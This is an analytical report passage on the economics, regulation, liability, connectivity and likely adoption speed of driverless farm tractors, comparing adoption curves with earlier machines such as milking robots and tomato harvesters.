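If a large tractor takes 0.1 hours an acre, a small driverless one that is five times slower takes 0.5. Supervising the small one for 10 percent of the time then uses 0.05 hours of labour an acre, half as much as driving the large one. Supervising it for 20 percent of the time uses 0.1 hours, the same as driving the large one.

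Cheap machinery can still be profitable if it needs some supervision. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues found that their overall results held with up to 50 percent supervision on site. But *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) found that constant supervision eliminated almost all the gain on small and medium-sized farms and gave larger farms a greater advantage. *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues, 2022) found that constant supervision often made driverless farming more expensive than conventional farming. It also found that in some cases more supervision than the minimum raised profits, presumably because someone nearby can restart a stopped machine sooner.

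One person can watch several machines in the same field, which makes each extra machine cheaper. *How will regulation influence commercial viability of autonomous equipment* (Shockley, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) used a later Kentucky model to compare one supervisor per machine with one for the whole fleet. With a shared supervisor, the most profitable number of tractors rose from two to three.

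### Will small robots favour small farms?

Small robots could remove much of small farms' cost disadvantage. In the 2021 Kentucky model, driverless equipment raised returns by almost $33 an acre on a 500-acre farm and by about $14 on a 2,100-acre one. This cut the larger farm's advantage from about $27 an acre to $7.

Guidance and autosteer, however, spread first on large farms, and the best-known driverless tractors are either large machines fitted with autonomy kits or part of fleets on very large estates. Strine and colleagues note that the sensors and software cost about the same whatever the size of the tractor, so their cost per acre is lower on a large one.

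A large farm can buy ten small robots as easily as a small farm can buy one, and it can better afford a failed experiment. Martinsson and Storm (2025), in *Conceptualization of How Adopting Novel Technology Induces Structural and Behavioral Changes*, argue that a technology suits small farms when it is cheap, needs little supervision and can be bought in small units. Even then, it removes a reason for farms to grow but doesn't give small farms an advantage. Large farms will therefore probably still adopt first, but if cheap, small machines reach the market, small farms should catch up sooner than they did with autosteer.

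Some evidence suggests that such machines could compete on large farms too. Strine and colleagues report that Herron's thesis, *Economics of Small vs Large Scale Production Platforms in Row Crop Agriculture* (2025), found small machines cheaper than large driverless ones for growing grain. AgWeb describes a Sabanto study in which, excluding labour, three mid-sized driverless tractors sowed 10,000 acres for $6.27 an acre, compared with $18.88 for one large conventional rig. Sabanto sells the kits, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but they show the same saving on machinery as the English model.

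### Scattered fields and hired machines

Farm size alone can be misleading, because two 5,000-acre farms may have fields of very different sizes. If the farmer spends 40 minutes travelling to and from the tractor for each tillage pass over a field, those trips take up about a quarter of the driving time that the machine replaces on a 40-acre field. With fields of that size, the threshold in the tillage example rises from 5,300 acres to about 7,400. With 320-acre fields, it rises only to about 5,500.

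When Strine and colleagues increased the average field from 54 to 81 hectares, the gap between driverless and conventional farming hardly changed. Small machines are better suited to small or awkwardly shaped fields because they turn easily and can work around trees and poles.

As with spraying drones, a contractor could spread the $18,500 a year over a dozen farms. But a tractor and its ripper don't fit in a van, so someone has to move them by road, and driverless tillage loses part of its advantage with each move. Tillage customers also want the work done in the same few weeks. Sabanto offered driverless fieldwork as a service in 2022 and now sells kits, which is at least weak evidence that contracting was the harder business.

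### Waiting for the next tractor

Most farmers will probably wait until a tractor needs replacing before buying a driverless one, as they do with milking parlours. Strine and colleagues assume that combines and planters last seven years and tractors ten. If every farm replaced its tractor after ten years and a third of buyers chose a driverless one, adoption would rise by only about three percentage points a year. In practice it would rise more slowly, because large farms sell their old tractors to smaller farms, which use them for many more years.

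Retrofit kits shorten the wait, but Deere's kit fits only fairly recent tractors, so farmers who buy second-hand will have to wait until those get cheaper. Some may also hold off for a better kit, as early tractor buyers had reason to. If the kit in the tillage example became obsolete after three years instead of seven, it would cost about $27,000 a year and need 7,700 acres to pay for itself. In a survey of 151 British farmers who supply the supermarket chain Tesco, 48 percent wanted subsidized trials before committing to new technology, according to FarmingUK's *Farm tech uptake grows but cost barriers still bite* (2026).

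Low crop prices make the wait for driverless machines longer. Strine and colleagues used five-year average prices, which put corn at about $5.15 a bushel, but it sold for closer to $4 in 2025. A bushel saved by timely work was therefore worth about a fifth less than the study assumed, and farmers had less money for machinery. Purdue's August 2026 survey of American farmers found them more optimistic about the future but still cautious about large investments.

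Financial trouble can also lead a farmer to adopt a driverless machine. Morgan reports that Kentucky farmer Quint Pottinger automated his planting after a conversation with his lender left him to choose between cutting costs and leaving farming. A farmer who adds a driverless kit to an expensive tractor, instead of selling the tractor as Pottinger did, does not have the same incentive.

### Wages and immigration

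The wages of foreign workers matter to grain farms as well as fruit growers. The H-2A visa programme lets American farms hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs they can't fill locally. The US Department of Labor certified about 275,000 such jobs in fiscal 2020 and about 385,000 in fiscal 2024. Miller describes a North Dakota grain farm that employs H-2A workers from South Africa and Ukraine.

The minimum wage for H-2A workers rose from an average of about $14 an hour in 2020 to about $18 in 2025, but consumer prices rose nearly as fast. Employers also pay for housing and travel, so each worker costs more than the wage. In October 2025 the US Department of Labor changed how it calculates the minimum, which lowered it for most jobs. In the tillage example, a cut in labour costs from $20 an hour to $18 would raise the farm size at which the driverless machine pays for itself from 7,900 acres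 to about 8,800.

Stricter immigration enforcement works in the opposite direction, because about four in ten hired crop workers have no legal right to work in the United States. But most of these workers are on farms growing fruit, vegetables and other crops that need a lot of labour. Miller reports that labour makes up 40 percent of production expenses on fruit and nut farms and 42 percent in greenhouses and nurseries, compared with 12 percent across all farms. On the Purdue grain farm, hired labour costs only about $7 an acre, so even doubling the wage would hurt the farm less than a small drop in the price of corn.

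Losing immigrant workers would therefore increase demand most for machines that can pick fruit or thin lettuce, and few of those are ready to buy. When the Bracero programme ended, growers of such crops also lost workers and had few machines to replace them, and many planted less. Driverless tractors are closer to ready, but grain farms can still usually hire someone to drive a tractor.

Taylor Nelson, a Nebraska farmer, spoke for Deere at the 2022 launch of its driverless tractor, which he hoped would spare him from hiring extra help at harvest. He tested one on his farm, but by 2025 he had stopped waiting for the technology and was recruiting skilled workers instead.

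## Liability, safety rules and rural connections

A safety rule, an insurance premium or a gap in mobile coverage can each stop the sale of a driverless tractor that would otherwise pay for itself. The tillage kit in the earlier example costs $18,500 a year and saves $3.51 an acre, so it breaks even at about 5,300 acres if a person spends 10 percent of the driving time supervising it. If a rule requires someone to stay with the tractor all the time, the kit saves no wages and can't break even on a farm of any size. An extra $1,000 a year for insurance or internet access raises the break-even size by only about 285 acres.

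### California's operator rule

California has such a rule in its workplace safety code, which requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* dates the rule to 1977. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving tractors.

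According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the operator may ride elsewhere on the machine, but must stay within 10 feet of the controls with a clear view of the path and anyone nearby, and the machine can go no faster than 2 miles an hour. At that speed, the 17-foot ripper in the tillage example would cover about 4 acres an hour instead of 10, and the farm would still be paying someone to ride on it.

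The rule applies only to workplaces. Agri-Pulse reports that a 2024 memo from Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, allows driverless machines if no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, thinks a field without employees is not a place of employment. Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her interpretation by the end of August 2026, so growers who rely on it take some legal risk.

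A lot of farm work is done in otherwise empty fields. Tillage, the job that Deere's kit does, rarely needs anyone else there. GUSS's driverless sprayers have worked in Californian orchards for years, and growers have to keep other workers away from spraying anyway. Near Hopland, six Saga Robotics robots move through 200 acres of organic vineyard at night, killing mildew with ultraviolet light. They weigh about 900 pounds each, and a person in the field controls them. The rule matters most for daytime work in orchards, vineyards and vegetable fields, where crews prune or pick close to the tractors.

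### Two petitions and a shortage of data

Berg's *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* records that in November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers asked California to change the rule. Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of driverless equipment. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the petition.

Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, tried again in December 2021. Its *Petition 596* says that the tractors stop whenever a person comes within 7 feet, and claims that this "completely eliminates the risk" to a worker who falls in front of one. That claim was too strong, because a tractor moving at 5 miles an hour covers 7 feet in about a second, and in that time the software has to recognize the person and the brakes have to stop the machine.

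The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected Monarch's petition in June 2022 by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Its decision cited Cal/OSHA's view that the existing rule clearly covers self-driving tractors. The Mendocino Voice reports that the board also considered a new rule "premature". The board told its staff to follow a trial that Monarch was running under an experimental variance, a temporary exemption for testing. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

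Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told The Mendocino Voice that the process was already stuck. Unions wanted data from Californian farms, but the rule forbids the unsupervised work that would produce it. More experimental variances could provide that data, but by late 2025 only Monarch had gone through the variance process, and Agtonomy, the Californian software company, had applied. Data from other states would help too, but accident reports there rarely distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones.

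Even perfect reporting would take years to settle the matter, because so few machines are at work. If a fleet runs for n hours without a serious injury, the highest injury rate still consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If ordinary tractors caused one serious injury per million hours, showing that driverless ones are no worse would take 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 250 machines, each working 1,000 hours a year, would need 12 years to reach that total.

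In November 2024 the board ordered its staff to set up an advisory committee, which last met in August 2025. The staff then proposed four options: allowing only small, slow machines near workers, requiring a safety driver or observer during testing, approving every machine before commercial use, or leaving the rule alone. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, warned the board that young companies raise money in 18-month cycles and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for permits.

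None of this had changed the rule by September 2026. California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) reports that the legislature passed an employment bill on 31 August without a compromise that would have allowed driverless machines on farms statewide and required reports on injuries and displaced workers. The bureau, which lobbies for farmers, blames opposition from labour groups and says California is the only state with such a ban. Agtonomy's chief executive, Tim Bucher, told Western Livestock Journal that "in every other state, we operate freely."

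The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's agenda for 17 September has no item on driverless farm machines (*Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board Meeting*, 2026). Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists no date for another advisory committee meeting. Meanwhile, California has begun permitting companies to test heavy driverless trucks (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

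### Europe's machinery law and the voluntary standards

The European Union (EU) does not generally require a driver at the controls of a tractor in a field. Its new Machinery Regulation mainly governs what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. On 20 January 2027 it replaces a 2006 directive, and it explicitly covers autonomous mobile machines, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from CEMA, the European farm machinery makers' association. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

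Cross-Border Magazine's *New European 'Machinery Regulation' to cover emerging agricultural technologies* lists new requirements for autonomous machines, including a defined working area and the possibility of a supervisor. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine from a distance but need not control it continuously, so the farmer can save most of the driver's time. If a safety function relies on machine learning that keeps changing its own behaviour, an independent body must assess that function. A manufacturer can probably avoid this assessment by training its obstacle detection beforehand and then freezing it.

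The changeover could delay some deliveries because the regulation has no transition period. Interempresas' *Maquinaria agrícola* warns that a machine placed on the market after the start date must comply even if the buyer ordered it in 2026. Machines placed on the market earlier follow the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Dutch company AgXeed already sells driverless tractors in Europe under that directive, so sales were possible without a newer law. Some manufacturers may have waited for the final requirements, but that would explain a delay of a few years at most.

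Standards give manufacturers a more detailed way to show that a machine is safe. The main one is ISO 18497, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2018 for highly automated farm machines. It is fairly general, as its subtitle, "Principles for design", suggests. A 2024 revision has separate parts on obstacle protection, operating zones and testing, which should make it more useful to a regulator.

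Britain's 2023 code of practice for autonomous farm machinery, BS 8646, includes advice for the people who use the machines. It is voluntary, so a farmer can run a driverless tractor without following it. After an accident, though, a court might well treat the code as evidence of what a careful farmer would have done. The code could therefore help sales, because farmers and insurers can use it to judge which precautions are reasonable.

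### Who pays for an accident

When a driverless tractor injures someone, several parties may owe compensation. The farmer may have been negligent, for example by sending the tractor into a field where people were working. In most US states, the manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in the machine, even if it took reasonable care. A dealer who mounted a camera badly may share liability, and so may a software supplier, although US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

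Injured employees usually claim on their employer's workers' compensation insurance. It pays regardless of fault and largely prevents them from suing the employer, but they can still sue the manufacturer. Many states don't require small farms to buy this insurance, which leaves those farmers more exposed to lawsuits.

Retrofit kits make it harder to decide who is at fault. AGCO's kit fits a Deere tractor, so if the tractor fails to stop, AGCO could blame the brakes and Deere could blame the kit. The farmer or the injured person might need expensive experts to work out which failed.

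A new EU directive makes some liability claims easier and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not cover damage to property used only for business, so a farmer who loses a crop would usually have to rely on the contract or on other national laws.

Farmers bear most of the risk of crop damage under ordinary contracts, because machinery warranties commonly cover repairs to the machine but exclude lost crops. If one row of a 20-foot, eight-row planter stays blocked for a day on 100 acres of corn worth $760 an acre, the farmer could lose up to $9,500. The neighbouring plants would make up for part of that loss, but the warranty might pay only for a new sensor.

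Insurance could stop a sale even if driverless tractors are safe, because insurers have so few past claims to go on. The expected yearly cost of injury claims is:

claims = hours a year × injuries per hour × cost per injury

In the tillage example, one pass with the ripper and one with the cultivator take a total of 0.13 hours an acre, so a kit working on 5,000 acres runs for about 650 hours a year. If a serious injury costs $5 million, the expected claims are $3,250 a year at one injury per million hours and $32,500 at one per 100,000 hours. A premium near the lower figure would be annoying but affordable, while one near the higher figure would exceed the yearly cost of the kit. An insurer that doesn't know which rate is right might charge too much or refuse to cover the machine.

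There is little public evidence that farmers are often unable to get insurance for autonomous machines. The early users whose experiences are best known had trouble with blowing leaves and seed refills, but apparently not with insurers. Their experience is weak evidence, because a farmer who couldn't get insurance would probably never have become a user.

No court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a driverless farm tractor. In the closest American cases, dairy farmers brought class actions against DeLaval and Lely over milking robots that allegedly did not work as promised, and both manufacturers settled for tens of millions of dollars. A farmer with a similar complaint against a small robotics company might win and still collect nothing, since several such companies have run out of money. This gives cautious buyers a reason to wait for a product from a large manufacturer.

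### What needs a live connection

A driverless tractor can do much of its work without the internet.

| Task | How the tractor does it | If the internet connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finding its position | Receives satellite signals | Continues |
| Correcting the position to a few centimetres | Receives corrections by local radio, satellite or mobile internet | Stops only if the corrections come over the internet |
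| Detecting obstacles and braking | Uses cameras and a computer on board | Continues |
| Sending alerts and pictures | Uses a live connection | Stops |
| Receiving maps and software updates | Uses an occasional connection | Can usually wait |

A lost connection should not make a well-designed tractor more likely to hit someone, but it makes each stop take more of the farmer's time. Suppose the tractor stops for a doubtful obstacle every two hours. With a good signal, the farmer can check a picture and restart it within a few minutes. Without one, the farmer may not know the tractor has stopped, and restarting it takes a 40-minute round trip. Four stops in an eight-hour day would take 2 hours and 40 minutes of the farmer's time, a third of the driving time the machine is meant to save. In the tillage example, that raises the threshold from 5,300 acres to about 7,100.

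Satellite internet is a cheaper option in open country. If a terminal and subscription cost $1,500 a year, the threshold is about 5,700 acres. Deere chose SpaceX's Starlink network in 2024 to connect machines in areas with poor mobile coverage. Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer, already monitors his planter by satellite. Tree canopies and steep hills can block the view of the sky, so orchards may benefit less.

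Mobile coverage in the fields is often poor. According to a headline linked from FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026), 17 percent of farmers have a reliable signal across their farm. In the United States, 85 percent of farms had internet access in 2023, but a connection in the farmhouse may not reach a tractor two miles away.

McFadden and Raff found that American dairy farms with precision technology, including milking robots, were more likely than others to have high-speed internet. But these farms also had more cows, newer barns, and younger and better-educated operators, any of which could explain part of the difference. Some farmers probably paid for a faster connection because they had bought a robot. The correlation therefore doesn't show that bringing broadband to a farm would lead it to automate.

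### The solar storm of May 2024

Satellite steering can fail even where the internet works. On 10 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in two decades reached the Earth while many Midwestern farmers were planting corn. It disturbed the upper atmosphere, which satellite signals pass through. Corrections from a fixed station work only if the station and the tractor have almost the same errors. During the storm, the atmosphere varied so much over short distances that their errors differed, and some receivers lost satellite signals altogether. Some farmers stopped planting. They could have steered by eye, but crooked rows would not have matched the lines their machines would follow later in the season.

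Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, told NASA that farms affected by the storm lost about $17,000 each on average. If such a storm came once every 20 years, the cost would average $850 a year per affected farm, though weaker storms can also cause problems. A driverless tractor would be more vulnerable than one with autosteer because nobody would be on board to take over.

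The storm does not seem to have turned farmers against satellite steering. Dealers' estimates of its use were about the same in 2025 as in 2023.

### Repairs and dealer support

Breakdowns are expensive in farming because the work has to happen within a few weeks. If a driverless kit is out of order for 5 days of a 25-day tillage season, the farmer loses a fifth of that season's saving and has to find a driver at short notice.

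A farmer may also be unable to repair the equipment without a dealer. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, alleging that it kept its full diagnostic software for its dealers, forcing farmers to pay more for repairs. Since 2024, Colorado has required manufacturers to give farmers access to repair tools, parts and manuals. Such laws could make a driverless tractor cheaper to own, but recalibrating its cameras would still take considerable skill.

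Repair restrictions probably don't explain much of the slow adoption of driverless tractors. Autosteer spread to most major American cropland while farmers complained about many of the same restrictions. A farmer whose kit breaks can also drive the tractor by hand until the dealer arrives.

The number of trained mechanics may matter more. FarmingUK reports concerns about skills among dealers and service companies as well as farmers. A dealer with only two customers who use driverless machines has little reason to train a specialist, which gives other farmers little reason to buy one of the machines there.

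### Are the rules the main obstacle?

Driverless tractors are legal in most US states, yet fewer than 100 farms were using Deere's system in late 2025. Safety rules therefore can't explain the slow uptake in those states. Repealing California's rule would not have added many farms either, because the system is for large tractors tilling open fields, and most farms that need it are outside California.

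Banning driverless tractors prevents few sales to grain farmers, because for most of them the machine still costs more than a driver and they wouldn't buy it anyway. Aviation rules may have had a larger effect on spraying drones, which were cheap and saved rice farmers a great deal of work.

Europe also provides little evidence that safety law is the main obstacle. Companies could sell driverless tractors there before the new regulation, and Deere gave Europe's smaller fields as one reason for launching in North America first. The regulation may even help a little if a single set of requirements makes it easier to sell the same machine across the EU.

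In December 2026 the technology company Hexagon published *Fields of the Future*, a report with contributions from the machinery makers Fendt, Horsch and AgXeed, among others. According to FarmingUK, the barriers it lists are mostly practical: price, reliability, skills, poor rural connections and farmers' scepticism. The report also predicts that farmers will start with tractors that they drive to the field and then leave to work alone, as Deere's customers do.

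Hexagon sells positioning equipment for driverless machines, including the AgXeed tractor that Jeremy Clarkson leased for his television farming series. It benefits when the technology sounds promising, so its admission that price is a problem is fairly credible. It has more to gain from stressing poor mobile coverage, which strengthens the case for the kind of onboard technology that it and its partners sell. The list of barriers is also based on the opinions of people in the industry, and FarmingUK does not estimate how many sales each barrier prevents.

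California's rule could affect orchards and vineyards much more than grain farms. The state grows about three-quarters of the country's fruit and nuts, so a company developing a driverless orchard tractor can't offer the machine's full benefit in the largest American market. This could discourage investment in machines that growers in other states would also buy. John Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the advisory committee that California's choices would influence the rest of the country.

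Comparing similar orchards in California and Washington state would be a good test of the rule's effect, but it would require counts of driverless machines in both states. Godwin's office in Mendocino County doesn't register or inspect the machines, and learns about new ones through growers, field days and public announcements. Monarch's failure doesn't establish the rule's effect either. The rule kept the company from selling growers in California, its home state, a tractor that could work unattended around their crews, but it was free to sell one in other states and still ran short of money.

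## The speeds compared, and how earlier forecasts fared

Among the farm machines with enough data to fit a curve, the growth rate of adoption ranges from about 0.1 a year for Dutch milking robots to about 1.5 for California's tomato harvester. At those rates, adoption would take about 42 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling for the robot, and about three for the harvester. Driverless tractors are too new to have a measured growth rate, so forecasters have to use another machine's, and the choice of machine can change the forecast by forty years. Manufacturers and dealers have published forecasts for many years, and most of those whose target dates have passed were too high.

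### From three years to forty

| Machine and period | Measured as a share of | First sale | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Growth rate | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester, 1964–68 | California's processing tomatoes | 1961 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 1.53 | 3 years |
| Cotton picker, 1950–70 | US cotton | 1940s | 5–10 | about 15 | 0.29 | 15 years |
| Spraying drone, 2023–25 | Acres in US dealers' areas | about 2015 | not yet | not yet | 0.25, very rough | 18 years |
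| Milking machine, 1940–50 | US dairy cows | before 1920 | over 20 | over 30 | 0.22 | 20 years |
| Guidance, 2001–16 | US corn acres | mid-1990s | 9 | 19 | 0.21 | 20 years |
| Variable-rate lime, 2000–17 | Acres in US dealers' areas | 1995 | 7 | 26, then fell back | 0.12 | 37 years |
| Tractor, 1920–59 | US farms | early 1900s | about 25 | about 50 | 0.11 | 40 years |
| Milking robot, 2018–23 | Dutch dairy farms | 1992 | 17–20 | not yet | 0.10 | 42 years |
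| Driverless tractor | US farms of 2,000 acres or more | 2022 or 2025 | not yet | not yet | no estimate | no estimate |

The years to 10 and 50 percent adoption are counted from first sale, and some are estimates from the fitted curve. All the growth rates assume a ceiling of 100 percent. Most use only the first and last year of the period, and a logistic curve can pass through any two rising points, so those fits don't test whether adoption followed an S-curve.

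Other sources support the estimate of how quickly the tomato harvester spread. De la Peña (2013) puts the machines' share of the crop at about 1 percent in 1963 and 95 percent in 1968, which gives a growth rate of 1.51. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* puts it at 0.5 percent in 1961 and 70 percent in 1966, which gives a growth rate of 1.23 and a 10-to-90 time of 3.6 years. In The Henry Ford's figures, the number of machines doubled between 1965 and 1966, from 250 to 512, while their share of the crop rose from 20 to 70 percent, so a forecaster with only the sales figures would have missed much of the change.

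Some of the gap between fast and slow machines comes from what was measured. The tractor's 10-to-90 time is 40 years when measured by farms and 32 when measured by farm horsepower. The tractor figures also cover a whole country, while the tomato harvester figures cover one crop in one state. Farm closures affect several of the rates too. Without them, the Dutch milking robot's growth rate would be about 0.04, and its 10-to-90 time would be close to a century. Similar changes raised the tomato harvester's rate somewhat, since de la Peña reports that the machine pushed out small growers and that production moved to flatter land around Fresno.

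The table doesn't show farm machines spreading faster now than they used to. The milking robot went on sale ninety years after the first tractors and has spread at about the same rate, and the machine that spread fastest dates from the 1960s. The table covers few machines, and nearly every one has a different explanation for its speed, so we can't tell from it what makes a machine spread quickly. It does give a range of speeds, and a forecast outside that range needs a good argument.

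### Guidance in corn, worked through

Farmers used guidance on 5.3 percent of US corn acres in 2001 and 58.4 percent in 2016. With a ceiling of 100 percent:

growth rate = [ln(58.4 / 41.6) − ln(5.3 / 94.7)] / 15 = (0.34 + 2.88) / 15 ≈ 0.215

10-to-90 time = 4.39 / 0.215 ≈ 20.5 years

A lower ceiling makes the same two observations look faster, because 58.4 percent is then closer to the end of the process.

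| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate | 10-to-90 time | Predicted share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 20.5 years | 91% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 18 years | 77% |
| 70% | 0.27 | 16 years | 69% |

Dealers estimated 74 percent for 2025, little changed since 2021, according to Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer. Dealers' estimates cover all field crops in their areas, but in the 2010s they were close to USDA's figure for corn, so a ceiling between 70 and 80 percent looks more likely than 100. Figures for the largest farms, which have the most to gain, are consistent with that. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, guidance was used by 73 percent of the largest corn farms in 2016, 82 percent of the largest winter wheat farms in 2017 and 68 percent of the largest soybean farms in 2018.

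The data point for 2016 is uncertain. An earlier chart from the USDA Economic Research Service gives 67 percent of corn acres for that year, and a presentation by Mosheim, an economist at the agency, gives 55 percent. With a ceiling of 100 percent, those figures imply 10-to-90 times of 18 and 21 years. The choice among the three official figures for corn in 2016 therefore changes the estimate by about three years, a little less than the choice of ceiling does.

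The ceiling matters even more for variable-rate lime. The *2017 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson, Lowenberg-DeBoer and Bradford, 2017) shows dealers' estimates rising from 8 percent of acres in 2000 to 40 percent in 2017. The 2025 estimate was also 40 percent. If the ceiling is about 50 percent, the 10-to-90 time is 25 years instead of 37. Variable-rate liming would then have spread nearly as fast as guidance and stopped once it had reached the fields where it was worth doing. The data up to 2017 are consistent with both the 25-year and the 37-year estimates.

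### Driverless tractors at three borrowed speeds

Fewer than 100 American farms were running Deere's driverless tillage system in November 2025, as Reichenberger reports, out of roughly 80,000 farms with at least 2,000 acres. Call that 0.1 percent. The wait until 10 percent of those farms have one is:

years = [ln(0.1 / 0.9) − ln(0.001 / 0.999)] / growth rate = 4.71 / growth rate

| Speed borrowed from | Growth rate | Years to 10% | Year of 10% | Year of 50% |
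|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 0.11 | 43 | 2069 | 2089 |
| Guidance | 0.215 | 22 | 2047 | 2058 |
| Tomato harvester | 1.53 | 3 | 2028 | 2030 |

This is an exercise, not a forecast. For the tomato row to hold, the number of farms would have to more than quadruple every year, from about 80 to 8,000 by the end of 2028. California's growers adopted machines at roughly that rate when they were about to lose most of their pickers, but grain farmers face no comparable shock.

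The starting share is uncertain because other companies also have a few hundred machines at work. Counting those could raise the share to 0.4 percent, which would bring the guidance date forward by six or seven years.

A more serious problem is that machines seem to spread much faster in their first years than the later curve implies. If tractors had always spread at 0.11 a year, they would have been on 0.1 percent of American farms in 1887, well before anyone was selling them in numbers. The same calculation puts Dutch milking robots at 0.1 percent in the early 1960s, about thirty years before the first sale. At very low shares the logistic curve is nearly the same as compound growth, so at the rate for guidance, the number of users would grow by only 24 percent a year. Starting from 80 farms, that would add 19 in the first year, and a few keen dealers could sell to more than that. Griliches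 left out observations below 5 percent of the ceiling when he fitted his corn curves, and driverless tractors are far below that level.

Counting from first sale avoids this problem and gives much earlier dates. Guidance took about nine years to reach 10 percent, milking robots 17 to 20, and tractors about 25. If driverless tractors were first sold between 2022 and 2025, they would reach 10 percent in 2031–34 at the pace of guidance, 2039–45 at the pace of milking robots, or 2047–50 at the pace of tractors. The tomato harvester took three to four years. At that pace, driverless tractors first sold in 2022 would already be at 10 percent, or nearly there.

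These dates are probably the better guide, though they don't account for how few farms have the machine so far. For adoption to reach 10 percent by the end of 2033, the number of farms with the machine would have to grow by nearly 80 percent a year, to about 145 by late 2026 and 255 by late 2027. A count from Deere would show fairly soon whether the early date is still possible.

Equipment dealers' forecasts vary about as widely as the curves do. Precision Farming Dealer surveyed dealers on when they guessed driverless tractors would make up 10 percent of new tractor sales. Of the five answers it published, three were 2030, one was 2040 and one was 2050. Even if the earliest guess is right, driverless tractors would reach 10 percent of farms years later, because tractors last so long.

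### The forecast that half the cows would have robots

Dairy Global's *Milking automation is gaining popularity* (January 2015) collected manufacturers' forecasts. Robots were then milking about a quarter of the cows in Denmark and the Netherlands, and several manufacturers expected them to milk half the cows in north-west Europe by 2025.

Even the leading countries fell short of that forecast. About a third of Dutch dairy farms had robots in 2023, and at the recent growth rate the share would still have been under 40 percent in 2025. In Denmark, robots were milking 34 percent of the cows in recorded herds in July 2026, a year and a half after the forecast's target date. If the 2015 baseline was right, the Danish share rose by about 9 percentage points, not the 25 the manufacturers expected.

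The chief executive of SAC, a Danish manufacturer, made several more forecasts in the same article:

- He expected robots to reach 20 to 25 percent of North American cattle by 2025. American farms with robots produced 6 percent of the country's milk in 2021, so the United States was far behind, although Canada may have done better.
- He expected the cost of buying and maintaining a robot to halve. American farmers were still paying $150,000 to $200,000 for one around 2021, about what early Dutch buyers had paid in euros.
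- He expected less than 5 percent in China, where labour was cheap and herds were huge. This was probably right.

Harm Ypma of GEA, another manufacturer, thought robotic arms built into ordinary parlours might become more popular than box robots within five to ten years. Such arms are still rare, and probably fewer than ten American farms had a robotic carousel in 2024.

The manufacturers may have been misled by what they saw in their order books. Dairy Global reports that about half of farmers building a new dairy were already choosing robots. But most farmers weren't building. If 50 percent of buyers choose robots, and parlours last 18 years, as the later Dutch figures suggest, a country that starts at 25 percent gets to:

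share after 10 years = 50 − (50 − 25) × (1 − 1/18)^10 ≈ 36 percent

That is very close to what happened. Some of the agreement is luck, because closures raised the Dutch share and robots later made up well over half of new Dutch installations, many of which replaced older robots. Still, anyone could have done this calculation in 2015, and it would have been more accurate than the industry's forecast.

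### Dealers' three-year plans

In the 2017 Purdue survey, farm suppliers estimated the share of land in their area that farmers were managing with each technology, and forecast the share for 2020. In a later survey, suppliers estimated the actual 2020 share for 14 of those technologies. They had forecast an average gain of 13.5 percentage points but later reported a gain of 8. They were too optimistic about 13 of the 14.

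The 2022 survey asked dealers about their own businesses instead, including which services they would add by 2025. The table shows some results from both rounds.

| Technology | What the share counts | At the time | Forecast three years ahead | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and autosteer | Acres, 2017 | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Variable-rate fertilizer | Acres, 2017 | 38% | 54% | 44% |
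| Variable-rate seeding | Acres, 2017 | 13% | 30% | 19% |
| Drone photography | Acres, 2017 | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Variable down pressure on planters | Acres, 2017 | 14% | 28% | 31% |
| Robotic weeding | Dealers, 2022 | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Robotic scouting for pests and weeds | Dealers, 2022 | 6% | 21% | 8% |
| Spraying or seeding by drone | Dealers, 2022 | 23% | 42% | 27% |
| Leaf-colour sensors for nitrogen | Dealers, 2022 | 18% | 35% | 12% |

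Planters that adjust how hard they press into the soil were the only technology to exceed its forecast. They work without maps or soil samples, which may have helped.

Of the forecasts in the table, the one for leaf-colour sensors was furthest off, since fewer dealers offered them in 2025 than in 2022. The forecasts for robots were only slightly more accurate. On farmers' fields, dealers saw about 60 percent of the gain they had expected, but for robotic weeding and scouting they saw only about a tenth of the expected gain, and gains of one or two points could easily be noise. The dealers' plans were also not quite predictions, since dealers made them in 2022, when crop prices were high, and may have dropped some when prices fell.

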